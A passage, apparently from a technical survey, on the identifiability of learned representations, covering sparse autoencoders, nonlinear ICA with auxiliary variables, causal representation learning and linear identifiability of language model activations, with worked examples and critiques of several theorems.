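Sparse autoencoders, the kind that interpretability researchers use most, are a different case. Their decoder is linear, and they replace independence with the assumption that few features are active at once. They also have more features than the activation has entries, which Manring and Huang's theorem does not allow. The rotation construction does not apply to them directly, but they have their own ambiguity. Suppose the learned directions include (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (3, 1) can then be

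3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) or 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1).

Both versions are exact and use two features, but they differ in which features are present. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some sets of directions, there is always a second encoder that reconstructs the activations equally well but activates different features on some inputs. Two training runs can therefore learn the same directions and still decompose the same activation into different features.

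They recommend measuring how well independent runs agree, up to the order and signs of the features. If runs disagree, they cannot all have found the true features, but agreement does not guarantee that they have, as with the stock models. They also show that the codes become nearly unique if reconstruction is good, the features that occur together have nearly perpendicular directions, and features appear in varied enough combinations. The variety matters because no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always occur together, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

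According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, overlapping directions are probably unavoidable in language models. The survey describes recent work that fine-tunes the language model together with the autoencoder and forces the directions to be perpendicular. This makes the features easier to recover, but they are features of the fine-tuned model, and the original may have worked differently.

### What a label fixes

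A map that researchers fit to a named variable does not have this problem, because each activation comes with the variable's correct value as a label. If the label for the pair (0.9, 0.5) is the value of *s*₁, a map that outputs 0.82 instead of 0.9 makes an error that training can correct. With unlimited data, the best prediction for each activation is the average label of the inputs that produce it, so only one function is optimal. The theorem by Locatello and colleagues doesn't apply, since it concerns methods that use only *x*.

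The label gives no information about activations that never occur in the data. As with probes, it also does not show that the network uses the variable.

Labeling one variable also doesn't determine the featurizer's other coordinates, such as whether to use *h*₁ or *h*₂ in the two-neuron example. Distributed alignment search (DAS) determines even less, because it trains on outputs after swaps instead of on labels for the variable.

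## How an auxiliary variable can identify hidden sources

A label that gives a source's value specifies exactly what the unmixing map should output, but researchers rarely have one for every source. An auxiliary variable *u*, such as the time or experimental condition of each data point, is a weaker kind of label that can also help. The distribution of the sources changes with *u*, though *u* doesn't reveal their values. The same unmixing map must produce independent coordinates for every value of *u*, which rules out most false solutions.

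For example, suppose two independent Gaussian sources both have variance 1 in condition A, while in condition B the first source has variance 4. In A, the sources form a round cloud, so they stay independent after a rotation by 45 degrees. In B, the cloud is stretched along the first source, and the same rotation gives coordinates with a correlation of 0.6. Data from both conditions can therefore rule out the rotation, which data from A alone could not.

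### Guessing the time segment

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into one of the first general proofs that nonlinear mixtures can be unmixed. Their method, time-contrastive learning, works on time series:

1. Cut the series into segments and number them.
2. Train a neural network to guess which segment each data point came from.
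3. Discard the network's final layer, which only computes weighted sums, and keep the features *h*(*x*) from the layer before it.
4. Run linear ICA on these features.

The classifier never sees the sources, but its best possible answer depends on them in a simple way. Take three equally long segments in which two zero-mean Gaussian sources have variances (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4), and call them A, B and C. The odds that a data point came from B rather than A are the ratio of its probability densities in the two segments. Each density equals the density of the sources divided by the factor by which the mixing function stretches space at that point. This factor is the same in both segments, so it cancels:

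log *p*_B(*x*) − log *p*_A(*x*) = ⅜*s*₁² − log 2

The odds of B are therefore 0.5 when *s*₁ is 0 and about 2.2 when *s*₁ is 2, regardless of *s*₂ or how complicated the mixing is. Comparing C with A gives the same formula with *s*₂ in place of *s*₁. A network that predicts these odds perfectly must have features whose weighted sums give *s*₁² and *s*₂².

The general argument is similar. If the log density of source *i* in segment *τ* is *λ*ᵢ(*τ*)*q*(*s*ᵢ) plus a constant, a perfect classifier satisfies

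Σ (*λ*ᵢ(*τ*) − *λ*ᵢ(1)) *q*(*s*ᵢ) = *w*_τ · *h*(*x*) + constant,

where *w*_τ holds the final layer's weights for that segment. Each segment after the first gives one such equation. If the *λ*s vary in enough different ways, which takes at least *n* + 1 segments for *n* sources, one can solve the equations for every *q*(*s*ᵢ). Each is then a weighted sum of the features, and linear ICA is supposed to find the right weights.

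For Gaussian sources with changing variances, *q* is a multiple of the source's square, so the source's sign is lost. Hyvärinen and Morioka show that the sign can be recovered in principle, because the surface where a source equals 0 divides the observations into two halves. They add that this may be very hard in practice.

In a simulation with 20 sources, their method recovered the *q*(*s*ᵢ) reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, where three other methods failed. More segments improved the results, while more layers in the mixing network made them worse. They also trained the method on magnetic recordings of nine people's brains at rest. The resulting features were better than those from other methods at predicting what kind of stimulus people were receiving. The features are therefore useful, but this result can't confirm that the method found the true sources, because nobody knows what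 those are in a brain recording.

### From time to any auxiliary variable

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, extended the result beyond time segments. In their framework, *u* can be a class label, the previous data point in a series, or the sound that accompanies an image. They assume that the sources are independent for each fixed *u*:

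log *p*(*s* | *u*) = Σ *q*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *u*)

This is weaker than ordinary independence. For example, heating bills and coat sales both rise in winter but could still be independent within each month.

The method finds the sources by training a classifier to distinguish real pairs (*x*, *u*) from pairs with shuffled values of *u*. The classifier's score must be a sum of terms, each of which depends on *u* and a single feature. With unlimited data and an invertible feature map, each feature provably becomes a function of one source, provided that *u* affects the sources in sufficiently varied ways. This condition requires 2*n* + 1 suitable values of *u*.

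The number 2*n* comes from counting unknowns. Treat the true sources as functions of the learned features, and write the log density in terms of each. Now differentiate with respect to two different features. The classifier's score is a sum of separate terms, so it drops out, which leaves

Σ (*a*ᵢ*q*ᵢ″ + *b*ᵢ*q*ᵢ′) = *c*.

Here *q*ᵢ′ and *q*ᵢ″ are derivatives of the log density of source *i*. They change with *u*, while the unknowns *a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ and *c* stay fixed. Subtracting the equation for one value of *u* from the others removes *c*, leaving 2*n* unknowns. If 2*n* further values of *u* give independent equations, every *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ must be 0. Since *a*ᵢ is the product of source *i*'s derivatives with respect to the two features, no source can depend on both.

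### Five conditions for two sources, 41 for twenty

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved a related theorem whose requirements are easier to count. They assume that *x* = *f*(*s*) + noise. The mixing function *f* can be any injective function, meaning that different sources never give the same output, and there may be more observed variables than sources. The sources (which they call *z*) follow

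*p*(*s* | *u*) = Πᵢ [*Q*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ) / *Z*ᵢ(*u*)] · exp[Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ(*s*ᵢ) *λ*ᵢⱼ(*u*)].

The product runs over the *n* sources and the sum over *k* statistics *T*ᵢⱼ for each source. For a Gaussian source, these statistics are *s* and *s*². The parameters *λ*ᵢⱼ(*u*) set the weight of each statistic for each value of *u*, *Q*ᵢ is a fixed base shape, and *Z*ᵢ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The main condition is that there are *nk* + 1 values of *u*, numbered from *u*₀ to *u*ₙₖ, for which the matrix

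*L* = (*λ*(*u*₁) − *λ*(*u*₀), …, *λ*(*u*ₙₖ) − *λ*(*u*₀))

is invertible. Each column lists how all *nk* parameters differ from their values under *u*₀. There are also milder conditions on the noise, which Gaussian noise meets, and on the statistics, which must be differentiable almost everywhere and not redundant.

Now suppose that a second model of this form, with sources *s̃* and statistics *T̃*, predicts the same distribution of *x* for every *u*. The theorem says that

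*T*(*s*) = *A* *T̃*(*s̃*) + *c*

for some invertible matrix *A* and constant vector *c*. The proof again subtracts the log density under *u*₀, which removes the base shapes and the stretching factor. This leaves *nk* linear equations, and inverting *L* solves them.

Two Gaussian sources with changing means and variances have *n* = 2 and *k* = 2, so the theorem needs 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 conditions. The parameters of a Gaussian with mean *μ* and variance *σ*² are *μ*/*σ*² and −1/(2*σ*²). In this example, each condition after the first changes one of them:

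| Condition | Source 1 | Source 2 | Change in the four parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*₀ | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 1 | none |
| *u*₁ | mean 1, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| *u*₂ | mean 0, variance ½ | mean 0, variance 1 | (0, −½, 0, 0) |
| *u*₃ | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 1, variance 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| *u*₄ | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 0, variance ½ | (0, 0, 0, −½) |

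The four changes form an invertible matrix. Conditions whose parameters vary randomly and independently almost surely satisfy the requirement too. For twenty such sources, the theorem requires 20 × 2 + 1 = 41 conditions. If only the variances change, *k* is 1 and the numbers fall to 3 for two sources and 21 for twenty. The theorem shows that these numbers are enough, but not that fewer always fail.

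Hyvärinen and colleagues say that Gaussian sources with changing means and variances are too simple for their theorem. They seem to be mistaken, because changing the mean and variance can alter the first and second derivatives of the log density separately, which is what their condition requires. The theorem also needs 2*n* + 1 values of the auxiliary variable for *n* sources, which is 5 values for 2 sources and 41 for 20.

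Khemakhem and colleagues tested a variational autoencoder that uses *u* on data with two sources and five conditions. It recovered the sources up to a rotation and a sign flip, which they call trivial changes. Only quarter turns are trivial here, because any other rotation would mix the sources. An ordinary variational autoencoder did not separate the sources. In a larger test, with five sources and 40 conditions of 1,000 data points each, the recovered sources had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. The ordinary version and two others designed for disentanglement failed to recover the sources.

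Khemakhem and colleagues also claimed in the published paper that the theorem covers discrete observations, such as strings of zeros and ones, but they withdrew this claim after finding an error in the proof. A function from continuous sources to discrete observations can't be injective, although their experiments suggest that recovery may still be possible.

### Why shifting only the means is not enough

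Even when identification succeeds, the order and scale of the sources remain ambiguous, which is usual and harmless. But the matrix *A* in the theorem can also mix the sources, and Khemakhem and colleagues add conditions to rule this out. If each source has two or more statistics, it is sufficient for the statistics and the mixing function to be smooth enough. If each source has only one, that statistic must be non-monotonic, meaning that it both rises and falls, as *s*² does.

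Gaussian sources whose means shift while their variances stay fixed break this last condition, because their only changing statistic is *s* itself. Let two sources have variance 1 and the following means:

| Condition | True means | Means after a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| *u*₀ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| *u*₁ | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| *u*₂ | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) |

The sources form a round cloud in every condition, and the rotation only moves the clouds' centers. The rotated coordinates are therefore still independent Gaussians with variance 1 and means that change with the condition. Adding conditions doesn't help identify the sources, because each new cloud is also round.

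The auxiliary variable still reduces an unlimited choice of nonlinear maps to a choice among linear ones. But linear ICA can't recover the sources within any single condition, because they are Gaussian there. It could recover them from the pooled data if the two means also varied independently of each other across many conditions. The last step of time-contrastive learning relies on a similar assumption, which Khemakhem and colleagues consider unrealistic when there are few segments.

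Changing variances avoid the problem because *s*² is never negative and is 0 only at *s* = 0. Suppose a recovered source *r* satisfied *r*² = *αs*₁² + *βs*₂² with both weights nonzero. If both weights are positive, *r* is 0 only at the point where both true sources are 0. But *r* is a coordinate of a smooth invertible map, so it must be 0 along a whole curve. If either weight is negative, the right side is negative somewhere, but *r*² cannot be. One weight must therefore be 0, so each recovered source depends on only one true source.

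### How the other conditions fail

If *u* changes only one of three Gaussian sources, the other two have the same distribution in every condition. One can then rotate those two freely, as if there were no auxiliary variable.

Having too few conditions can prevent identification even when every source changes. For example, suppose three zero-mean Gaussian sources all have variance 1 in one condition and three different variances in the other. The theorem requires four conditions in this case. A point's density depends only on *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² in the first condition and only on a differently weighted sum in the second. Both sums stay constant along certain curves. Moving every point along its curve at the speed given by the equations for a freely spinning rigid body leaves both distributions unchanged but mixes all three sources.

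Data from too few conditions to identify the sources fully can still determine them in part. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu et al., 2026) analyzes models in which a change of *u* adds a weighted sum of the sources, plus a constant, to their log density, as happens when the sources are Gaussian and only their means shift. If the weights for the observed conditions span only some directions, the data still determine the sources' components in those directions, up to a linear map and a shift. The other components can remain arbitrary.

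Having many conditions doesn't help if the sources' distributions always change in the same way. Suppose two zero-mean Gaussian sources have variances (1, 1), (4, 4), (9, 9) and so on. The cloud of points is round in every condition, so any rotation of the sources fits the data. In the theorem, the two sources' parameters always change by the same amount, so *L* has two identical rows and can't be inverted.

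Sources that remain dependent for fixed *u* cause a different kind of error. Suppose the sources are workers' salaries and their total pay, and *u* is the employer. Total pay is salary plus bonus, so salary and total pay are dependent within each company. If salary and bonus are independent within each company, a method that looks for independent sources will return salary and bonus. This result is a valid description of the data and meets every condition of the theorem, but total pay is not one of its coordinates.

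A badly chosen auxiliary variable *u* can make the sources dependent given *u*. For example, if *u* records whether *s*₁ + *s*₂ is positive, then a positive sum and *s*₁ = −1 together imply that *s*₂ is above 1. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore warn against computing *u* from *x* itself.

Training can also fail when all the assumptions hold. Khemakhem and colleagues created data in which one observed variable was the second source, whose mean changed a lot between segments. A time-contrastive classifier could predict the segment accurately from that variable alone, without unmixing the other source. In theory, a perfect classifier would still need the exact density ratios, but on a finite data set the shortcut was enough for high accuracy. The variational autoencoder avoided this problem because it has to model the whole distribution of *x*.

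### Interventions on one variable at a time

Causal representation learning drops the assumption that the hidden variables are independent, since one may cause another. For example, salary partly determines total pay. To identify the variables without that assumption, researchers can use data from interventions on the process that generates the observations.

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) uses interventions that set one hidden variable to a fixed value. It trains an autoencoder to reconstruct all the data, with the added requirement that one of its coordinates stay constant across the data from each intervention. In the pay example, suppose the intervention fixes total pay at 4,000 while salaries continue to vary. If only a linear ambiguity remains, the coordinate is

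*α* · salary + *β* · total pay + constant.

The variable can stay constant while salaries vary only if *α* is 0, so it must represent total pay. The bonus could not stay constant, because it has to fall whenever salary rises. Interventions can therefore identify the correct description in a case where relying on independence alone would have led to the wrong one.

The other hidden variables must still cover their usual range during the intervention. If fixing total pay also fixed salaries, a coordinate for salary would be constant too. The main results also assume a polynomial mixing function, for which one intervention per variable is enough. For other functions, the paper uses interventions at several values of each variable. If total pay were fixed only at 4,000, a curved coordinate could be constant there but vary with salary when total pay is 5,000.

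### Predicting conditions that nobody has tried

Yi and colleagues show that many of these proofs share a step. They call *u* an attribute and the sources concepts, and they study the difference log *p*(*s* | *u*) − log *p*(*s* | *u*₀). They prove that if two models predict the same data under every observed attribute, an invertible map connects the models' sources and preserves these differences. In a causal model, the difference contains only the terms for variables whose mechanisms the intervention changed, because the other terms cancel.

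To identify the sources, one still has to show that only harmless maps preserve the differences. Yi and colleagues rely on the arguments in the earlier papers for this step. Their theorems also require every concept value to have a positive density under every attribute, so they cover interventions that change a variable's distribution but not those that fix its value exactly.

Newer work by Yi and colleagues concerns attributes that are missing from the data. Without further assumptions, a model's parameters for a new attribute could be anything. But suppose each attribute is a combination of ten possible drugs, and the drugs change the log density only through individual effects and interactions between pairs. Yi and colleagues prove that if two such models agree on 56 of the 1,024 combinations (no drug, each drug alone and each pair), they agree on all of them.

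The models have to agree only on the distribution of the observations, so their sources can still differ. A model can therefore make correct predictions about new conditions without having found the right sources.

### How much data the methods need

The theorems on nonlinear mixtures assume unlimited data. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, gives a formula for the number of samples:

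*N* = Θ((*d* + log(1/*δ*)) / (*ε*²Δ))

Here *d* is the number of sources, *ε* is the error (1 minus the average correlation with the true sources), and *δ* is the allowed probability of failure. Δ measures how much the distribution of the sources differs between the two most similar conditions, and Θ means that the formula holds up to a constant factor. Under this formula, halving the error would take four times as many samples.

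There are good reasons to doubt this result. It only requires the conditions to vary enough that Δ is positive, meaning no two are identical. That holds in the example where *u* changes only one of three Gaussian sources, but rotating the other two by 45 degrees doesn't affect the data. The error is then about 0.2 however many samples there are. The argument that fewer samples can't suffice also has a gap. It compares problems with different sources but the same mixing function, so a single unmixing map solves them all.

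Jiang's experiments don't support the formula's dependence on the error either. With ten sources and five conditions, increasing the data from 500 to 10,000 samples should have reduced the error by a factor of about 4.5. In the best of 15 training setups, the fitted trend showed a reduction of less than 1%. Jiang blames imperfect optimization and points out that the error fell when training started near the true solution, but it fell only from 0.576 to 0.513. Having only five conditions may be part of the problem, since Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem would require at least eleven for ten sources.

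Other experiments appear to confirm, with almost perfect fits, that the required number of samples grows in proportion to *d* and to 1/Δ. In one, 5,000 samples are reportedly enough for an error of 0.10 with ten sources. In another, with the same number of samples and sources and the same Δ, the reported errors are between 0.53 and 0.65, so the suggested rule of thumb of 500*d*/Δ samples for an error of 0.10 is unreliable.

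More is possible when the mixing is linear. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) proves finite-sample guarantees for hidden variables that influence one another. Its method recovers the causal graph, the mixing matrix and the targets of the interventions, which researchers don't need to know or design in advance. The number of interventions grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, because each intervention can affect several variables at once. So few might be enough because different variables can be affected by different combinations of interventions. Five interventions have 32 possible combinations, enough for each of twenty variables to have its own.

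## What identifiability theory says about language models

The theorems on auxiliary variables concern whether data determine the hidden sources behind them. Another identifiability result applies more directly to language models and doesn't involve hidden sources. Under this result, if two models always give the same probabilities for the next word, their final activations differ only by a linear map.

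### Why equal probabilities imply a linear map

A language model turns a text *x* into a final activation *f*(*x*) and has a vector *g*(*y*) for each word *y* in its vocabulary. It scores each word by the dot product of the two vectors, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*′)), summed over all words *y*′.

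Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, gave a short proof:

1. Divide the probabilities of two words, *a* and *b*. The denominators cancel, so log *p*(*a* | *x*) − log *p*(*b* | *x*) = *f*(*x*) · (*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*)).
2. Suppose a second model, with activations *f*′ and word vectors *g*′, gives the same probabilities. Then *f*′(*x*) · (*g*′(*a*) − *g*′(*b*)) = *f*(*x*) · (*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*)) for every text.
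3. If activations have *M* entries, choose *M* pairs of words and make their difference vectors the columns of two matrices, *L* and *L*′. The *M* equations become *L*′ᵀ*f*′(*x*) = *L*ᵀ*f*(*x*).
4. If both matrices are invertible, *f*′(*x*) = *Af*(*x*), where *A* = (*L*′ᵀ)⁻¹*L*ᵀ is the same for every text.

The last step requires the differences between word vectors to span all *M* dimensions, which is called a diversity condition. This takes at least *M* + 1 words. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of about 50,000 items, so it has more than enough words.

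For example, suppose activations have two entries and the vocabulary is "yes", "no" and "maybe". Relative to the vector for "maybe", the first model's vectors are (1, 0) for "yes" and (0, 1) for "no", and the second model's are (1, 1) and (0, 1). If the first model's activation is (2, 1), its log odds relative to "maybe" are 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no". The second model has the same log odds only if its activation is (1, 1). In general, an activation (*a*, *b*) in the first model corresponds to (*a* − *b*, *b*) in the second.

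These models always behave the same, but their coordinates mean different things. Changing the second coordinate affects only the odds of "no" in the first model, but affects the odds of both words in the second. The theorem therefore doesn't show which linear coordinates are meaningful.

### Linear properties that equivalent models share

Without the diversity condition, part of an activation may have no effect on the output. If the vocabulary were only "yes" and "maybe", the second entry of the first model's activation would have no effect, so it could be any function of the text. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the theorem that covers this case and activations of different sizes. In this version, two models give the same probabilities exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their representations that affect the output.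 The other parts can differ in any way.

Marconato and colleagues used this theorem to study why linear properties are so common in language models. For example, a text might be followed by a question such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents this question linearly if a fixed linear map, plus a constant, takes the activation before the question to the activation after it, at least in the directions that matter for the answer. A linear probe on the text's activation can then predict the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" exactly. They prove that if one model has this property in the part of the activation that affects the output, every model with the same probabilities has it too, so the property depends only on how the model behaves.

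The same is true of some relationships between words. The vector difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the one between "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when the log odds within one pair are a fixed multiple of the log odds within the other after every text. The theorem guarantees this only for the parts of the vectors that affect the output, but researchers often see parallel differences in plots of whole vectors. Marconato and colleagues suggest this may be because real models satisfy the diversity condition or because training favors tidier solutions than the theorem requires.

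An invertible linear map can't make a variable linearly readable if it wasn't before. So if reading a variable from one model's final activations takes a nonlinear featurizer, it also takes one in every equivalent model that meets the diversity condition. The theorem doesn't establish whether any such variable exists.

### Similar predictions with different activations

Real models rarely give exactly the same probabilities, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee linearly related activations. They measured the difference in probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages log probability ratios with more weight on likelier words. They constructed pairs of models whose divergence approaches zero while their activations stay far from any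 linear relationship.

This is possible because the proof by Roeder and colleagues uses the log odds of every word, including very unlikely ones. Suppose two models both give "Paris" a probability of almost 1. One gives "Lyon" a probability of 10⁻⁶ and "banana" 10⁻⁹, and the other swaps these probabilities. The KL divergence between the models is only about 0.000007, but the log odds of "Lyon" against "banana" are +6.9 in one and −6.9 in the other. The final activations have to reflect this difference.

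Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar effect in image classifiers that performed about equally well but had dissimilar representations. They defined a stricter distance, based on how log probabilities vary, and proved that models close by this measure have similar representations. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure.

The theorem also covers only the final activation, because the model computes its output from that activation with dot products. Two models could reach equivalent final activations through different calculations. Most variables that interpretability researchers look for are in earlier layers. For example, the sum that Llama uses to add months appears in layer 18.

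Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and measured how well linear maps could align each pair of models at the last layer and at three earlier layers. The last layers were much more alike than the earlier ones, as one would expect from the theory. But the four models don't give identical probabilities, so this is evidence of a tendency and doesn't test the theorem directly.

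Even an exact linear relationship between two models' representations would not show that either model had found the variables that generated the text. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that such results relate learned representations to each other, whereas identifiability theory usually relates them to the true sources.

### Recovering a few concepts from filtered data

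Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, aim to recover only *n* chosen concepts instead of every hidden variable. Each concept is a direction *a* in a hidden space that may have many more dimensions. The data are a base set and several filtered sets, such as images of dark red objects. Filtering on one concept with a target value *b* changes the density of the hidden variables *z* to

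*p*_filtered(*z*) ∝ *p*_base(*z*) · exp(−(*a* · *z* − *b*)² / 2*σ*²).

Dividing by the base density leaves a function of *a* · *z* alone, so the concepts can depend on one another in any way in the base data. This is a major advantage for language, where concepts are rarely independent.

The method still assumes that the mixing function is differentiable and gives different outputs for different values of the hidden variables. It also assumes that the concepts' directions are linearly independent and that the filtering noise is Gaussian. The filtered sets must combine concepts and target values in varied enough ways. For any two concepts, one set must be filtered on the first but not the second, and another on the second but not the first.

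Under these assumptions, *n* + 2 data sets are typically enough to determine the values of *n* concepts up to order, scale and a shift. That is 22 data sets for 20 concepts, compared with 41 under the earlier theorem for sources with changing means and variances.

Rajendran and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with two to four concepts and up to eight hidden variables. The average correlation between recovered and true values ranged from 0.86 to 0.98.

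They didn't run this recovery procedure on a language model. For LLaMA-7B, they assumed that training had already produced a linear representation of truthfulness, and tested a way of steering with it. The method averages the differences between activations for true and false answers, giving more weight to examples that resemble the current question. It raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, from 25.7% to 29.5%. The existing method, which uses a plain average, reached 28.8% and changed the model's output probabilities less. The experiment doesn't test whether the theory can identify a concept in a real model.

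### Learning from differences between texts

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, instead use pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts but share others. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three concepts and share two. The autoencoder takes the difference between the two final activations and reconstructs it using as few nonzero coordinates as possible.

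Suppose there are two concepts and three equally common kinds of pair, in which only the first concept changes, only the second changes, or both do. The true coordinates (*δ*₁, *δ*₂) have an average of (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33 nonzero entries. The mixed coordinates (*δ*₁ − *δ*₂, *δ*₂) have (1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1.67, so requiring sparsity favors the true ones. But if both concepts always changed by the same amount, *δ*₁ − *δ*₂ would be zero whenever both changed, so the mixed coordinates would also average 1.33 and sparsity could not distinguish them from the true ones.

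The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the sizes of changes vary continuously, which is doubtful for all-or-nothing concepts such as whether a text is in English or French. It also assumes that:

- the model encodes concepts linearly;
- the directions of the concepts that vary are linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than entries in the activation;
- the observed changes span all of these directions;
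- for each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged include changes in every other concept.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the final layer of Gemma-2-2B, first with word pairs in which they controlled the differences and then with existing data sets. The table shows the correlation between learned coordinates and concept labels, where 1 is perfect. GemmaScope is a set of ordinary sparse autoencoders, and the linear probe was trained on the labels:

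| Data | Shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words: language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words: two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The shift autoencoder's clearest advantage over GemmaScope was on correlated concepts, as the theory would predict. The gains were smaller on the existing data sets, and the score for biographies had an uncertainty of 0.21. The linear probe did better on all four, so the shift autoencoder missed linearly available information.

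Steering results gave mixed support for the theory. A direction from English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects, while directions from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. But Joshi and colleagues found that giving the autoencoder more coordinates than there were concepts improved steering while substantially lowering the correlation with the labels. So good steering is not reliable evidence that a method has identified the concepts.

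The method can't discover a nonlinear code because it assumes a linear one. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) suggest in *How are linear representations learned?* that even this assumption may hold only roughly. They measured the cosine similarity between a concept's directions in two contexts, such as the directions from circle to square among red shapes and among blue ones. Perfectly linear encoding would give a similarity of 1, but in an image network they trained, the similarity leveled off well below 1. They also proved that common nonlinearities weaken the alignment in the networks they analyzed, and found evidence of this in the language model Gemma 4.

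Probes transfer less well between contexts when the directions are poorly aligned. Under Yang and colleagues' approximation, a probe that errs 2.3% of the time in a new context when the directions are parallel would err about 16% of the time if their similarity were 0.5 and nothing else changed.

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) allows for this variation. Its method uses labels for the concept and for each prompt's environment to split the concept's direction into a part shared by all environments and a part specific to each one, orthogonal to the shared part. The environment label is an auxiliary variable, but here it helps to describe a concept that researchers have already labeled, not to discover unknown ones.

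### Looking for a suitable auxiliary variable

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises the question of whether the assumptions behind identifiability hold in practice, and whether the remaining ambiguity is small enough for the task. For results that rely on an auxiliary variable *u*, the answers depend largely on what is used as *u*.

The theorems require the same mixing function for every value of *u*, so the same source values must always produce the same activation, apart from noise. The training step therefore cannot serve as *u*, because training changes the weights, which changes the activation for a given text.

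Using the prompt template as *u* creates a related problem, because the template's words affect the activation directly. If the template isn't one of the sources, the mixing function changes with *u*. If the template is a source, it has only one value for each *u*, and activations from different templates may not overlap. A classifier could then recognize the template without learning anything about the other sources. The theorems rule this out by assuming that every source value remains possible under every condition.

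Topic is a better candidate because texts on different topics can share many properties, and texts on many topics are easy to collect. With 50 topics, the earlier theorem could cover up to 24 sources whose means and variances both change, and Rajendran and colleagues' theorem could cover up to 48 concepts. But the second theorem would require each topic to act like one of its filters, which select only by the chosen concepts. Texts about law, for instance, may also be longer and more formal than others.

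The topics must also change the sources in independent ways. Researchers could partly check this by training a classifier to estimate the log odds of each topic against one reference topic. If many of these log odds are weighted sums of the others, the topics provide fewer independent shifts than there are log odds. But this check can't show that there are enough shifts, because nobody knows how many sources there are.

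Dependence within each topic is another problem. Mentions of Paris and France, for instance, would still be correlated among travel articles, so they would not be independent for fixed *u*. The methods of Rajendran and Joshi don't need this independence, but some dependencies are too strong for even pairs of texts to separate the variables. For example, hardly any pairs change a city's continent but not its country.

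If we treat country and continent in a shift autoencoder as single numbers, the coordinates (country + *m* · continent, continent) are just as sparse as the true ones for any *m*. Raising the second coordinate while holding the first fixed also changes the country, by an amount that depends on *m*. The data can't determine *m*, so they can't determine how to steer the continent alone.

Researchers can write pairs of prompts that differ in only a few concepts, but then they supply much of the knowledge the method was supposed to discover. Joshi and colleagues suggest that any two prompts from a data set can form a pair. But unrelated prompts may differ in more concepts than the activation has entries, which the theorem doesn't allow.

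### Variables in the data and in the network

Even if every assumption held, the theorems would guarantee recovery of the variables that generated the data. Interpretability researchers want to find the variables the network computes with, which can be different. In Llama's month problems, the variables that generate the prompt are the starting month and the number of months to add. A method that recovered both perfectly would still miss their sum, which exists only because of how Llama does the calculation.

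In these theorems, the network is part of the mixing function. The theorems require that different sources produce different activations, and many networks with random weights also meet this requirement. If the other conditions hold, a method could recover the same sources from an untrained network, so we could not infer from success what the network learned to compute in training. Methods that assume linear encoding are less prone to this problem, because a random network may not encode the sources linearly.

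*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* shows how identifiability could still help. It does not assume that the factors behind the data are the same as the variables in the algorithm. It starts with a featurizer whose coordinates are divided into blocks, one for each variable in the algorithm, and assumes that interventions on whole blocks match the algorithm exactly. It then proves that an invertible change of coordinates preserves this match for every such algorithm if and only if it transforms each block separately and then reorders the coordinates, provided that researchers keep track of which coordinates belong to which variable.

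The change from (*h*₁, *h*₂) to (*v*, *h*₂), where *v* = *h*₁*h*₂ and each neuron is +1 or −1, is not in this class. Setting *h*₁ to +1 overwrites one number in the original coordinates, but in the new ones it means setting *v* to the value of *h*₂. Reading *h*₁ now requires both coordinates. The operation has the same effect on the network, but *h*₁ no longer has its own block.

A change outside the class may preserve a particular algorithm. Suppose four such neurons form the blocks (*h*₁, *h*₂) and (*h*₃, *h*₄), and the algorithm uses only the product of each block. Multiplying both *h*₁ and *h*₂ by *h*₃ mixes the blocks but leaves the product *h*₁*h*₂ unchanged, because *h*₃² = 1.

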